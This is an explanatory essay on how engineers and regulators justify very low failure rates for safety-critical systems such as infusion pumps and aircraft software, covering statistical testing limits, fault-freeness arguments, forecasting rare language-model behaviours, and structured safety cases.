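A regulator can demand a probability of 0.999999 that a pump will never kill more than a hundred people, and the obvious way for the manufacturer to support that figure is a long run of tests without failure. Such a run puts an easily calculated limit on how high the failure rate can plausibly be. But the limit falls slowly as tests accumulate, and nobody could run enough tests to establish the rates that aviation requires. Engineers who claim those rates must be relying on something besides testing.

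### The rule of three

Suppose the engineer simulates *n* infusions on the bench and none would have been fatal. Assume that the infusions are independent and that each has the same chance *p* of being fatal.

1. The chance that one infusion goes well is 1 − *p*.
2. The chance that all *n* go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
3. A clean record becomes more surprising as *p* grows. To find the largest *p* that would still produce one 5 per cent of the time, she solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
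4. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

When *n* trials produce no failures, the rule of three puts the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate at 3/*n*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For ten trials, the exact limit is 0.26 and the rule gives 0.30. For thirty trials, the figures are 0.095 and 0.10. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than thirty.

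The pump's rate claim is that fewer than one use in ten million causes a fatal overdose, so the engineer needs about thirty million infusions without a fatal overdose to support it at the 95 per cent level. That level means that if the true rate were above the limit, a record this clean would occur less than 5 per cent of the time, not that the claim is 95 per cent likely to be true. To work out how likely the claim is to be true, she also needs a starting probability, as she did for the single bench test.

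Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra trials than supporting a much lower failure rate. For 99.9 per cent confidence the limit is 6.9/*n*, so she needs little more than twice as many trials. Supporting a rate a thousand times lower takes a thousand times as many.

Drug companies use the rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials. If none of 3,000 patients had liver failure, the risk could still be as high as one in a thousand. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators also want companies to use it for effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale, which can make a rare effect look more common than it is. The rule doesn't account for how thoroughly anyone looked for failures. If a test rig passes everything, even thirty million passes would not support any limit on the failure rate. *Systematic reviews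 of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no recorded harms to ask how thorough its detection methods were.

### A billion hours

Aviation regulators want certain critical equipment to cause fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need three billion failure-free hours to support a claim that its equipment meets that standard. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to log those hours.

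The target of one failure per billion hours is less extravagant than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that at this rate a fleet of a thousand aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in thirty years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. Their figure implies that the fleet flies about a hundred million hours in that time. The tests would have to last thirty times as long.

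Littlewood and Strigini also work out what an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate should expect after *t*₀ hours without a failure. The chance of surviving another *t* hours is

> *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

An observer relying only on the test record should give a system that has run without failure an even chance of running as long again. After a thousand failure-free hours, its chance of surviving a million more is about one in a thousand. To reach an even chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand, the observer must more or less believe before testing that the system will last that long.

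Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year. They took a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight and calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see it fail once. With one copy on test, the wait is over 1.1 million years. With ten thousand copies it is 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such an expensive system.

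Slow systems are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day, and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing takes only 1.3 years. The pump's dosing program is also slow, since it computes one dose per infusion. At a tenth of a second each, thirty million doses take about five weeks to test. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini observed that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence then depends more on whether the test equipment and the procedure for marking answers right or wrong are reliable.

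They also complained that readers thought they had proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in ten thousand demands. They had meant only that there is a limit to what each kind of evidence can support, and that this limit differs from system to system. Meanwhile, reliability requirements had risen. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had needed a failure probability of one in ten million per demand, and the one proposed for a newer reactor design needed one in a billion.

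### Repairs and spare copies

Testers usually repair the faults they find, so the program that goes on sale is better than the one that failed. *Reliability growth models* estimate the repaired program's reliability from the lengthening gaps between failures. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from six experimental programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, finding the last fault that had to be removed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

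Littlewood and Strigini explain why repairs bring diminishing returns. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures early, so the remaining faults are harder to find and fixing them improves reliability less. While testers debugged one military command system, its estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, but the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and testers can rule that out by testing only if they start a long failure-free run again.

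Another idea comes from hardware, where engineers install spare components and use the majority output. Suppose three teams each write a program for the same task, and each program is wrong once in a million runs. The system fails only when at least two programs are wrong together, which happens about three times in a trillion runs if the errors are independent. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system running once a second would then have about a one in a hundred million chance of failing in an hour. If the errors are not independent, they put that chance anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred.

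Testing cannot easily establish that programs fail independently, because testers would have to measure how often the programs fail together. In Butler and Finelli's example, each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Testers who took this as proof of independence would report a failure rate more than three hundred times too low.

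The independence assumption has also failed where researchers could check it. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini argue that programs written by people who never communicate may still fail together because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

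### No fault, or a fault that rarely shows

Tests measure how often a system fails, whereas inspection, proof and careful design are meant to leave no faults in it. A standard that prescribes careful methods and then assigns the product a failure rate of one in a billion confuses the two. Nobody has shown that a given set of methods produces that rate. But good methods might make it fairly probable that a simple product has no dangerous faults, and such a product will never fail dangerously, however long people use it.

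Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, builds on this idea, which he takes from Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. By a fault they mean a design fault that would cause a dangerous failure in the intended use. Let *F* be the probability that the software has no fault, and *q* the chance that it fails on any one use if it has one. The probability that it survives *n* independent uses is

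> *F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks as *n* grows but the first does not, so the probability of survival never falls below *F*. Suppose a system will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime and the buyer wants to be 90 per cent sure that it will never fail. If she relies on a failure rate, it must be about 1 in 100,000, and by the rule of three, showing that takes 300,000 tests without a failure. An *F* of 0.9 would give her the same assurance.

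Rushby applies this to aircraft. The figure of one in a billion comes from a requirement that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure during the whole life of an aircraft type, which may mean a hundred million flights or more. If a 0.9 probability of no such failure is enough to say that nobody should expect one, then *F* = 0.9 meets the requirement however many flights there are.

That leaves the other tenth. If the software does have a fault, and the fault brings down one flight in a hundred, few regulators would be content with a 90 per cent chance that it is absent. A record of safe use helps here because it makes such a high *q* implausible. After *r* clean uses, the probability of surviving *m* more is

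> [*F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *q*)^(*r* + *m*)] / [*F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *q*)^*r*].

Nobody knows *q*, but Strigini and Povyakalo show that it has a worst value. A fault with a large *q* would almost certainly have appeared already, and one with a tiny *q* will probably never appear. The worst fault is in between, rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear later. The method of assuming this worst value is called *conservative Bayesian inference*, and its predictions may be too pessimistic but never too optimistic. Their formula gives the following worst-case probabilities of surviving the remaining uses.

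| Clean uses so far, as a share of all uses past and future | *F* = 0.5 | *F* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| One in a hundred | 0.52 | 0.905 |
| One in ten | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Half | 0.83 | 0.97 |

Rushby's rule of thumb is that if *F* is above 0.9, the probability of survival is well above that floor once past clean use exceeds a tenth of total use (a ninth of the use still to come). "Well above" overstates a rise from 0.90 to 0.93. The worst fault in that row had a 77 per cent chance of staying hidden so far, but has only a 9 per cent chance of staying hidden in future. The clean record is therefore weak evidence against that fault, and most of the 0.93 comes from the 0.9 that the engineer assumed at the start.

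A less careful calculation can hide this. Suppose the engineer admits that she knows nothing about *q* and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Faulty software would then fail half the time on average. Although this assumption looks pessimistic, it lets a short clean record almost rule out a fault, because software that fails so often would soon show a failure. After 1,000 clean uses, with 9,000 to come, she would put the chance of a failure at 1 in 10,000. With the worst-case value of *q*, the chance is 7 in 100.

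An aircraft maker cannot complete even a tenth of the flights its fleet will make before selling any aircraft. It makes perhaps a thousand test flights, whereas airlines had flown the Airbus A320 family more than 150 million times by 2019. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) reply that regulators need confidence only about the next period of service. A thousand test flights can support the first few months of a small fleet, those months can support the next few with a larger fleet, and so on.

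This is a plausible account of how certification works, but the gradual approach does not make the first decision any safer. On the day of the first passenger flight, the guaranteed chance that the aircraft type will survive its whole life is still about 0.9. The approach adds the opportunity to stop, which works only if somebody investigates every incident. It also means that passengers supply the evidence, as patients would if a maker of infusion pumps did the same.

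A single failure caused by a design fault defeats the argument, because the probability that there is no fault is then zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength. When a product with a reputation for perfection fails, the sensible response is to take it out of service and find out why.

### Where the 0.9 could come from

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources. The first is the same organisation's record of similar products that proved free of faults. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for learning from such a record. If an observer starts with no opinion about a method's success rate and sees it succeed *n* times in a row, the probability that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A probability of 0.9 therefore takes eight successes, and 0.99 takes 98.

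Eight successes are encouraging, but the count is uncertain because a product that has run for years without trouble may contain a fault that nobody has triggered. Strigini and Povyakalo deal with this by replacing "no fault" with "a failure rate close enough to zero", which leaves the calculation almost unchanged. It is harder to judge whether the new product is similar to the old ones, because engineers have no agreed way to measure similarity between programs.

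The other source is the known effectiveness of the checks. Suppose programs of a certain kind contain two dangerous faults on average, and verification removes 95 per cent of such faults. An average of 0.1 faults per program remains, and if the faults occur independently, about 90 per cent of the programs have none. To make this estimate, the engineer needs records of how many faults verification misses. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting such records, even of how often formally "proved" properties turn out to be false.

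Bloomfield and Rushby find that it may be hard to reach 0.9 when using general-purpose methods to calculate *F* from a manufacturer's own safety argument by combining its doubts about each piece of evidence. If doubts simply add up, there is soon no confidence left in a large argument. In one of their illustrations, the total doubt is 0.16 at the second level of the argument, 0.64 at the third and complete at the fourth. They expect people to make the final decision by judging the case as a whole.

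Relying on assessors for the 0.9 is uncomfortable because Strigini and Povyakalo designed their method to avoid relying on experts' guesses about failure rates. They say people judge probabilities well when they soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Experts on critical software see few products and may wait decades to find out. Experience could at least correct the 0.9, though. If assessors give each of a hundred products a 0.9 probability of having no dangerous faults, and thirty turn out to have them, the assessors are overconfident. No such comparison is possible for a claimed probability of 0.999999999. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to test the theory that leads from assessed confidence in fault-freeness to predictions of failure-free operation.

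*F* must also allow for dishonest or hasty makers. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed because of design faults in a flight-control system called MCAS. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the crashes do not refute their account, since Boeing had not followed established safety practice. But a regulator deciding whether to accept a product does not yet know whether its maker cut corners. If one maker in five cuts corners, and each of their products has a 50% chance of being faulty, *F* cannot exceed 0.9 even if every other maker's product is perfect.

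### Learning from near misses

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that developers may find no comparable reasons to trust systems that use machine learning, because these systems lack the kind of design that could provide such reasons. But a language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, so even when a test produces no failures, testers can work out how likely the model was to give a particular harmful answer.

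*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses this information to predict how a model will behave when it handles far more queries than anyone tested. Each query has an *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model will respond to it with the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are negligible, and the danger comes from the few highest. The method takes the highest values seen in testing and fits them with an extreme-value distribution, a type of curve that describes the largest members of a sample. Hydrologists use such curves to estimate the height of a flood larger than any on record.

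Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of one in ten million, and the worst of 10,000 has a probability of one in a million. The testers have almost certainly seen no harmful answer, so by the rule of three they can conclude only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 queries will produce one. But the highest probability rose tenfold when the number of queries did. If that continues, the worst of ten million queries will produce the harmful answer once in a thousand attempts. The developers can block that kind of query before anyone sends it.

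The forecast depends on the test queries being representative of those users will send. Past usage or a small trial release can supply realistic queries, but people may change their questions when a new model can do more, and an attacker will look for queries that no sample contains. The forecast also depends on the trend continuing beyond the data. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* acknowledges that its forecasts lack uncertainty estimates and that future work could test how well each fitted curve matches the extremes. TEPCO's engineers also extrapolated from a record of past tsunamis, which included none caused by the kind of earthquake that later struck.

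One alternative is to search for the queries most likely to cause trouble. This needs no representative sample, but a search that finds nothing may only show that the searchers were not good enough. Another alternative is to keep measuring after release. Developers can then track how the highest elicitation probability rises as real queries arrive and revise the forecast, so they depend less on guessing correctly what users will ask.

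### Failures of a kind nobody has thought of

Testers can measure how close a model came to an unwanted behaviour only if they have specified that behaviour. The engineer has the same limitation, because her hazard analysis lists only faults that somebody imagined and may be incomplete.

Science has a corresponding problem, which the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford calls the problem of *unconceived alternatives*. Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if they have considered the true theory. Stanford argues from the historical record that they often had not. Nineteenth-century biologists, for example, defended theories of heredity without conceiving of later theories that fitted their evidence equally well. He concludes that today's scientists are probably in the same position with some of their fundamental theories.

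The argument is weaker for an infusion pump than for a theory of heredity, because engineers have built many pumps and the ways a motor, a sensor and a keypad can kill a patient are fairly familiar. It is stronger for a new kind of machine. In either case, it gives the engineer a reason to reserve some probability for failures she has not listed, but it does not establish how much.

Statisticians have a method for estimating part of it. During the Second World War Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good wanted to know how likely the next item in a sequence was to be of a type they had not yet met. The Good–Turing estimate is

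> (number of types seen exactly once)/(total number of observations).

To see why this works, suppose hospitals have sent in 1,000 reports of incidents with the pump, and 12 types of incident appear exactly once. Each of those 12 reports would have been a surprise had it arrived last, because none of the other 999 describes the same type of incident. If the next report comes from the same source as the others, the chance that it will be a surprise is therefore about 12 in 1,000.

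If those reports came from ten million uses, hospitals should expect an incident of a new type about once in 800,000 uses. The estimate doesn't show how many of these incidents would be fatal. If one in a hundred were fatal, incidents of unforeseen types would cause about 1.2 deaths in a hundred million uses, an eighth of what the rate claim permits.

The figure also depends on how the analyst sorts the reports. Few incidents count as new if she files every keying mistake under one heading, but nearly every incident is the first of its type if she separates them by drug, ward and hour. A change to the software would break the assumption that future incidents come from the same source as past ones. The estimate also requires past incidents, and a catastrophe that can happen only once has none, so a zero in the numerator would show only that nobody has seen one.

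### When the safety argument is wrong

There is one more possible failure that no hazard list contains, which is a mistake in the reasoning that connects the evidence to the verdict. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, she calculates it on the assumption that her argument is sound. The probability that matters to everyone else is

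> P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, she thinks the catastrophe unlikely, and gives that one chance in a thousand too. Her total is

> 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

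which is a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the calculated risk even smaller would not reassure her.

The chance that the argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. One study of medical journals estimated that they would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Ord and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error: an inadequate background theory, a model that leaves out something important, and a mistake in the calculation. To estimate how often calculation mistakes occur, they use figures from hospitals, where 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations involve a dosing error even though a life may depend on the dose. Risk analysts have more time to check their work, but Ord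 and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude better.

The other guess, the risk if the argument is flawed, is harder to defend. A reader who finds the argument flawed is left with her earlier estimate of the risk, because a bad argument doesn't make its conclusion false. In the example, that estimate might reasonably be one in a million instead of one in a thousand, which would make the total only two in a billion. Two people can use the formula to find where they disagree, but not to settle which of them is right.

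Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. Some people feared that this particle accelerator near Geneva would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists had not published a probability for this, but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, put it at less than one in 10⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. No one could be that sure of having made no mistake. If the chance of a flaw in the reasoning is one in a million, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in a billion, the total is one in 10¹⁵. That is still tiny, but it is 10²⁵ times Mangano's figure and does not depend on it. With the guesses of one in a thousand from the earlier example, the total would be one in a million, or an average of about 8,000 deaths in a population of eight billion.

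Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, doubt about an argument could lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. But when the estimate is one in a billion, there is hardly any room below it, so almost any alternative is higher. The correction is too small to matter for everyday risks such as a house fire, but an extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths warrants scrutiny.

Another objection is that if every argument may be flawed, no argument can reassure anyone. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the danger. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, both are flawed only once in a million. With the same one in a thousand risk of disaster when both are flawed, error adds one in a billion to the overall risk. But this calculation assumes that the arguments fail independently, an assumption that failed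 for the separately written programs. If both arguments use the same physical theory, and there is a one in ten thousand chance that the theory is inadequate, error adds about one in ten million, a hundred times as much as if the arguments were independent.

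## When do safety engineers count an argument as complete?

A regulator can check a manufacturer's reasoning, as well as its evidence, only if the manufacturer has written both down. Safety engineers record them in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The more general term is *assurance case*, which also covers arguments about other properties, such as security. Since nobody can exclude every possible failure, the writers of a safety case need a rule for when to stop. Some engineers count the doubts they have removed. The computer scientist John Rushby sets a stricter standard, under which the case is finished only when nobody can imagine new information that would change the verdict.

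### From evidence to the top claim

A safety case is easiest to read from the top down. The *top claim* is what the manufacturer wants the regulator to accept, for example that the pump meets the rate claim when trained nurses use it in hospitals. Subclaims support the top claim and may have subclaims of their own, with the evidence at the bottom. A reader can put "because" at each step down: the pump is safe because, among other things, its program computes the right dose, and the engineer believes this because the program passed its tests.

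Each step also needs a justification, and engineers can easily leave out part of it. Rushby's example is a claim that some software is correct. Test results and a description of how the engineers chose the tests may support the subclaim that they tested the software adequately. But the software on sale may be a later version, so the case also needs a subclaim that the two versions are the same, with records to support it. Correct software is also not enough to make a machine safe. In the Boeing 737 Max crashes, as far as Rushby knew in 2020, the flight-control software did what its requirements specified, and the mistake was in the requirements.

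Real safety cases are large. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) lists six published arguments, which contain on average about 370 claims, pieces of evidence and recorded doubts. An assessor cannot repeat all the work behind such an argument, so Bloomfield and Rushby expect her to understand the main line of reasoning and examine selected parts closely. But if the authors and the assessor both expect the system to be safe, they may notice the evidence that supports that expectation and overlook the rest. Rushby describes this confirmation bias as the main objection to safety cases.

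### Counting the doubts removed

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University developed a method, now called *eliminative argumentation*, that makes engineers look for reasons a claim might be wrong. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012), they start from Francis Bacon's idea that we become more confident in a hypothesis by removing reasons to doubt it. They call these reasons *defeaters*, meaning information that, if accepted, would remove the justification for a belief.

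Suppose the engineer argues from 10,000 correct test results that the pump's program computes the right dose for every patient. Three kinds of defeater could weaken her argument.

- A *rebutting* defeater contradicts the claim. For one rare combination of body weight and drug strength, the program computes ten times the right dose.
- An *undermining* defeater attacks the evidence. The test rig reports a pass whatever the program computes, so the program may not have given the right answers at all.
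- An *undercutting* defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim. The program did give the right answer 10,000 times, but none of the tests used the weight of a small child.

Only the rebutting defeater shows that the claim is false. If the rig is broken or the tests left out children, the program may still be correct, but the engineer has lost her reason for saying so. The distinction is useful mainly because a reviewer who understands it knows to question the evidence and the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

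In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough and colleagues work through an example close to the pump's keying mistakes. The claim is that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence is that experts reviewed the keypad and found no ambiguity, and that the device's logs show no mistakes by users. They identify six doubts about this evidence:

- the experts may have reviewed an earlier design;
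- their review may have been poor;
- the logs may be inaccurate;
- there may have been too few trials;
- the users may have been untypical;
- the conditions of use may have been untypical.

In the example, the engineers have removed the first four doubts but not the last two, so their confidence in the claim is "4 out of 6".

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who described the gatecrasher case, called such a score a *Baconian probability*. It is not a fraction, so 2 out of 4 is not the same as 1 out of 2. A score of 0 out of 4 means nobody has removed any doubts, not that the claim is false. A successful test raises the score only if it removes a particular doubt. Suppose the doubt is that the system might fail more than once in 15,000 tests. Once it has passed 15,000 tests, another 15,000 passes add nothing to the score, although by the rule of three they would halve the failure rate the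 engineer can rule out.

Goodenough and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small program made of four blocks of code. They consider only errors that show up every time a block runs. One successful test that runs three of the blocks raises the Baconian score from 0 to 3 out of 4. If each block has a one in a thousand chance of containing such an error, the ordinary probability that the program has none rises only from 0.996 to 0.999. They think the Baconian score better explains why the test should make us more confident. The score shows what the engineers have checked, but someone deciding whether to use the program would also want to know that an error was unlikely even before the test.

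The count ignores how serious each doubt is. An engineer who has removed nine doubts out of ten gets the same score whether the tenth is a faint label or a counterfeit chip that will kill the patient. Goodenough and colleagues concede that the number ought to reflect how likely or important each defeater is, but they leave the problem for later work. The threshold view has the opposite weakness, because it weighs the remaining failures but does not count them.

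The score also depends on how the engineers divide up the argument. The four-block program has only two routes through it, and the test follows one of them. If the engineers count routes instead of blocks, the score changes from 3 out of 4 to 1 out of 2, although the test is the same and one doubt remains either way. Goodenough and colleagues accept that nobody should compare scores from different arguments.

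In practice, a careless search can also produce a perfect score. A team that thinks of three doubts and removes them all scores 3 out of 3, while a team that thinks of 25 and removes 23 scores only 23 out of 25. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports a study in which eight practitioners developed safety cases with the help of a language model. About 23 per cent of the defeaters came only from the people and about 30 per cent only from the model, so either alone would have missed many. The study was small, but it shows that the number of doubts identified depends partly on who looks for them.

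Goodenough and colleagues have a partial answer. Their keypad argument includes the defeater that the engineers may not have identified every relevant design error, so the completeness of the search is itself something to check. But this defeater still counts as only one doubt, even though it may cover more possible failures than all the others together. A regulator would learn more from the list of remaining doubts than from the score, and Goodenough and colleagues say they too are mainly interested in the remaining doubts.

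Safety engineers stop looking for doubts when any further ones would not be credible. In the keypad example, they see no reason to question the statement that the reviewers followed accepted practice. If they cannot remove a credible doubt, they have to change the system or narrow the claim. For example, if a pump sometimes fails in the cold, the manufacturer can redesign it or claim only that it is safe above freezing.

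### No doubt that anyone can imagine

Rushby's criterion comes from work on the Gettier problem, which he illustrates with Bertrand Russell's example of a stopped clock. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock, and it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief about the time is justified and true, but it isn't knowledge. Around 1970 several philosophers, including Peter Klein, proposed that knowledge requires a justification with no defeaters. The fact that the clock has stopped is a defeater, because Alice would lose her justification if she learned it.

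Misleading defeaters are a problem for this proposal. Suppose a witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother has said that he is away and that his identical twin is in the library, but she has dementia and Tom has no twin. The witness knows none of this. The mother's statement is a misleading defeater, and it seems wrong to say that it stops the witness from knowing that Tom took the book. Philosophers therefore had to allow for defeaters that other facts defeat in turn, which threatens an endless regress.

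Rushby leaves this problem to philosophers. He says engineers cannot compare their beliefs directly with the truth, so they should aim for beliefs that are as well justified as possible. By his criterion, a safety case is *indefeasible* when no new information would change the verdict or, more realistically, when nobody can imagine any that would.

The more realistic version is much weaker. On the philosophers' account, Alice does not know the time because the clock has stopped, regardless of what she can imagine. But a team that relies on a broken test rig could meet Rushby's criterion if none of its members could think of a way for the rig to be wrong. Indefeasibility in his sense therefore does not guarantee knowledge. It is useful in practice because it obliges people to look for doubts, and a team needs little imagination to ask whether its test rig works.

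### Weighing evidence and drawing conclusions

Rushby treats the bottom of the argument differently from the rest. At the bottom, evidence supports a claim to some degree, and the engineer accepts the claim once the weight of evidence passes a threshold. He recommends measuring the weight of evidence *E* for a claim *C* by

> [P(*E* if *C* is true) − P(*E* if *C* is false)] / [P(*E* if *C* is true) + P(*E* if *C* is false)].

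The result is 1 if the engineer could not have the evidence when the claim is false, 0 if the evidence is equally likely either way, and negative if the evidence counts against the claim. In the earlier bench test example, the X-rays never flag a good chip and miss one bad chip in five, so a clean X-ray has a weight of (1 − 0.2)/(1 + 0.2), or about 0.67, as evidence for *No Bad Chip*. A pass on the bench was certain if the chip was bad and had a probability of about 0.91 otherwise, which gives a weight of about −0.05. This matches the earlier conclusion that the bench test was slight evidence *for* a bad chip. Rushby concedes that it is hard to find credible probabilities for such calculations, and that skilled people will usually judge the weight without them.

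Rushby requires every step from subclaims to a claim to be deductive, so that the claim must be true if all its subclaims are true. Many other engineers accept subclaims that only strongly suggest the claim. Rushby objects that this leaves room for a defeater. For example, an aircraft can be unsafe even if its wings, wheels and rudder are each safe, because the parts may interact. A step about timing is easier to make deductive. If three parts of a system run one after another and take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, the whole system meets a limit of 10 milliseconds, provided that passing data between them takes at most 1 millisecond in total.

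Once the evidence for a subclaim passes the threshold, Rushby treats the subclaim as a premise, so he relies on multi-premise closure. His logical check does not limit how much doubt accumulates across the subclaims, so someone also has to check that the total doubt is small enough.

### Doubts that more evidence can and cannot reduce

Testing covers only a sample of cases, so it can never exclude every failure. Rushby calls this kind of doubt *graduated*, because engineers can reduce it by degrees, with more tests or longer reviews, until they judge the evidence strong enough. He contrasts it with *noetic* doubt, which arises when something is wrong or missing and the evidence may therefore be worthless. Engineers must eliminate noetic doubts. If the test rig passes everything, or the engineers tested a different version of the program, more tests would not help.

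Eliminating the doubt about the rig does not make the engineer certain that it works. She might test it on ten pumps with known faults. If it rejects all ten, she has good evidence that it works, but this evidence comes from a sample too. She has replaced a noetic doubt with a graduated one, which is an improvement because she can now reduce it with more trials.

Rushby treats the completeness of a hazard list in a similar way. A safety case typically argues that the pump is safe because the engineers have dealt with hazards 1 to 100. This step is not deductive, since there may be a hazard 101. Rushby proposes adding the subclaim "These are all the hazards", which, together with the other subclaims, entails that the pump is safe. The engineers must then support it with evidence of its own, such as the method they used to find hazards, how thoroughly they applied it and how well it has worked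 before.

Rushby insists that this is "not a trick", and he is partly right. The uncertainty is as large as before, but it is now at a specific point in the argument, where a reviewer can find it and ask for evidence. For the pump, the evidence might include an estimate of how often hospitals report new types of incident. For a new kind of machine, there may be little evidence. If the completeness claim then misses its threshold, the engineers should conclude that they cannot yet call the machine safe.

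### Is the criterion too expensive or impossible to meet?

Critics could object that engineers would waste a lot of money investigating unfounded doubts. Rushby replies that in an indefeasible case they can dismiss such doubts quickly, because they have already considered and recorded the reasons for doing so. That may be true once the case is finished, but most of the cost comes from finishing it.

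His answer for less dangerous systems is better. He says engineers can save money by accepting weaker evidence, but not by leaving gaps in the argument. If a fault would only make the pump's display flicker, the engineer can run fewer tests, but she can't drop the subclaim that the display she tested is the one on sale. Aviation already adjusts its requirements to the risk. Its software guidelines list 71 objectives for the most critical of four levels and 26 for the least critical.

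Rushby also observes that, as of 2020, no civil aircraft had suffered a catastrophic failure attributed to software developed to the most demanding level. This record is impressive, but it is not a success for his criterion, because the method behind it lacks the explicit argument he recommends. As he notes, the guidelines require large amounts of evidence without explaining how it supports a conclusion.

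The more serious objection is that nobody can meet the criterion, because nobody can be sure of having thought of everything. Goodenough and colleagues agree that engineers will never identify all the potential defeaters. Rushby grants that claiming to have identified every necessary assumption is, in the abstract, hubris. But he prefers a team that states its assumptions and declares "this is where we make our stand" to one that merely admits it may have missed some.

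The disagreement is mostly about what the engineer commits herself to by signing. A hazard she missed would make the statement "These are all the hazards" false, but not "We have dealt with every hazard we know of". The bolder statement will make her more careful and give reviewers a definite claim to challenge, but it does not in itself make a missed hazard less likely.

How much the criterion would help therefore depends on whether somebody has already thought of the failure. TEPCO had calculated that a 15-metre wave was possible at Fukushima Daiichi, so its managers already had the information that would overturn their verdict. If they had applied Rushby's criterion honestly, they could not have called the argument complete, but equally careful managers who had never thought of such a wave still could have.

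### How Assurance 2.0 records the doubts that remain

Robin Bloomfield and Rushby have built the indefeasibility criterion into a method called Assurance 2.0. Anyone with a concern about a safety case attaches it to the relevant part of the case. Under the procedure in Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby's *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (2024), the team then either dismisses the concern or sharpens it into a specific defeater and investigates. If the defeater is mistaken, they refute it and keep the explanation so that nobody has to investigate it again. If it is correct, they must change the argument and perhaps the system, unless the flaw is minor enough to accept.

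Until the team resolves a defeater, their software marks the affected claim and every claim above it as unsupported. A single open question about the chips would leave the top claim unsupported, so the engineers could not call the case complete and promise to deal with the chips later. But the software treats each step as sound unless somebody objects. A step that nobody has read looks the same as one that five experts have approved, so the method depends on people who are willing to raise doubts.

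Some doubts will remain however hard people work. For example, an aircraft system may withstand any two simultaneous faults, and experience may suggest that this is enough, but three could still occur at once. Bloomfield and Rushby sort such *residual doubts* by risk, which is the likelihood of the problem multiplied by the harm it could do.

- A *significant* doubt is above the threshold for concern, so the engineers must remove it or reduce the risk.
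- A *minor* doubt is below the threshold, but many such doubts could exceed it together. Ten might be acceptable when a hundred are not.
- *Negligible* doubts stay below the threshold even when there are many of them.

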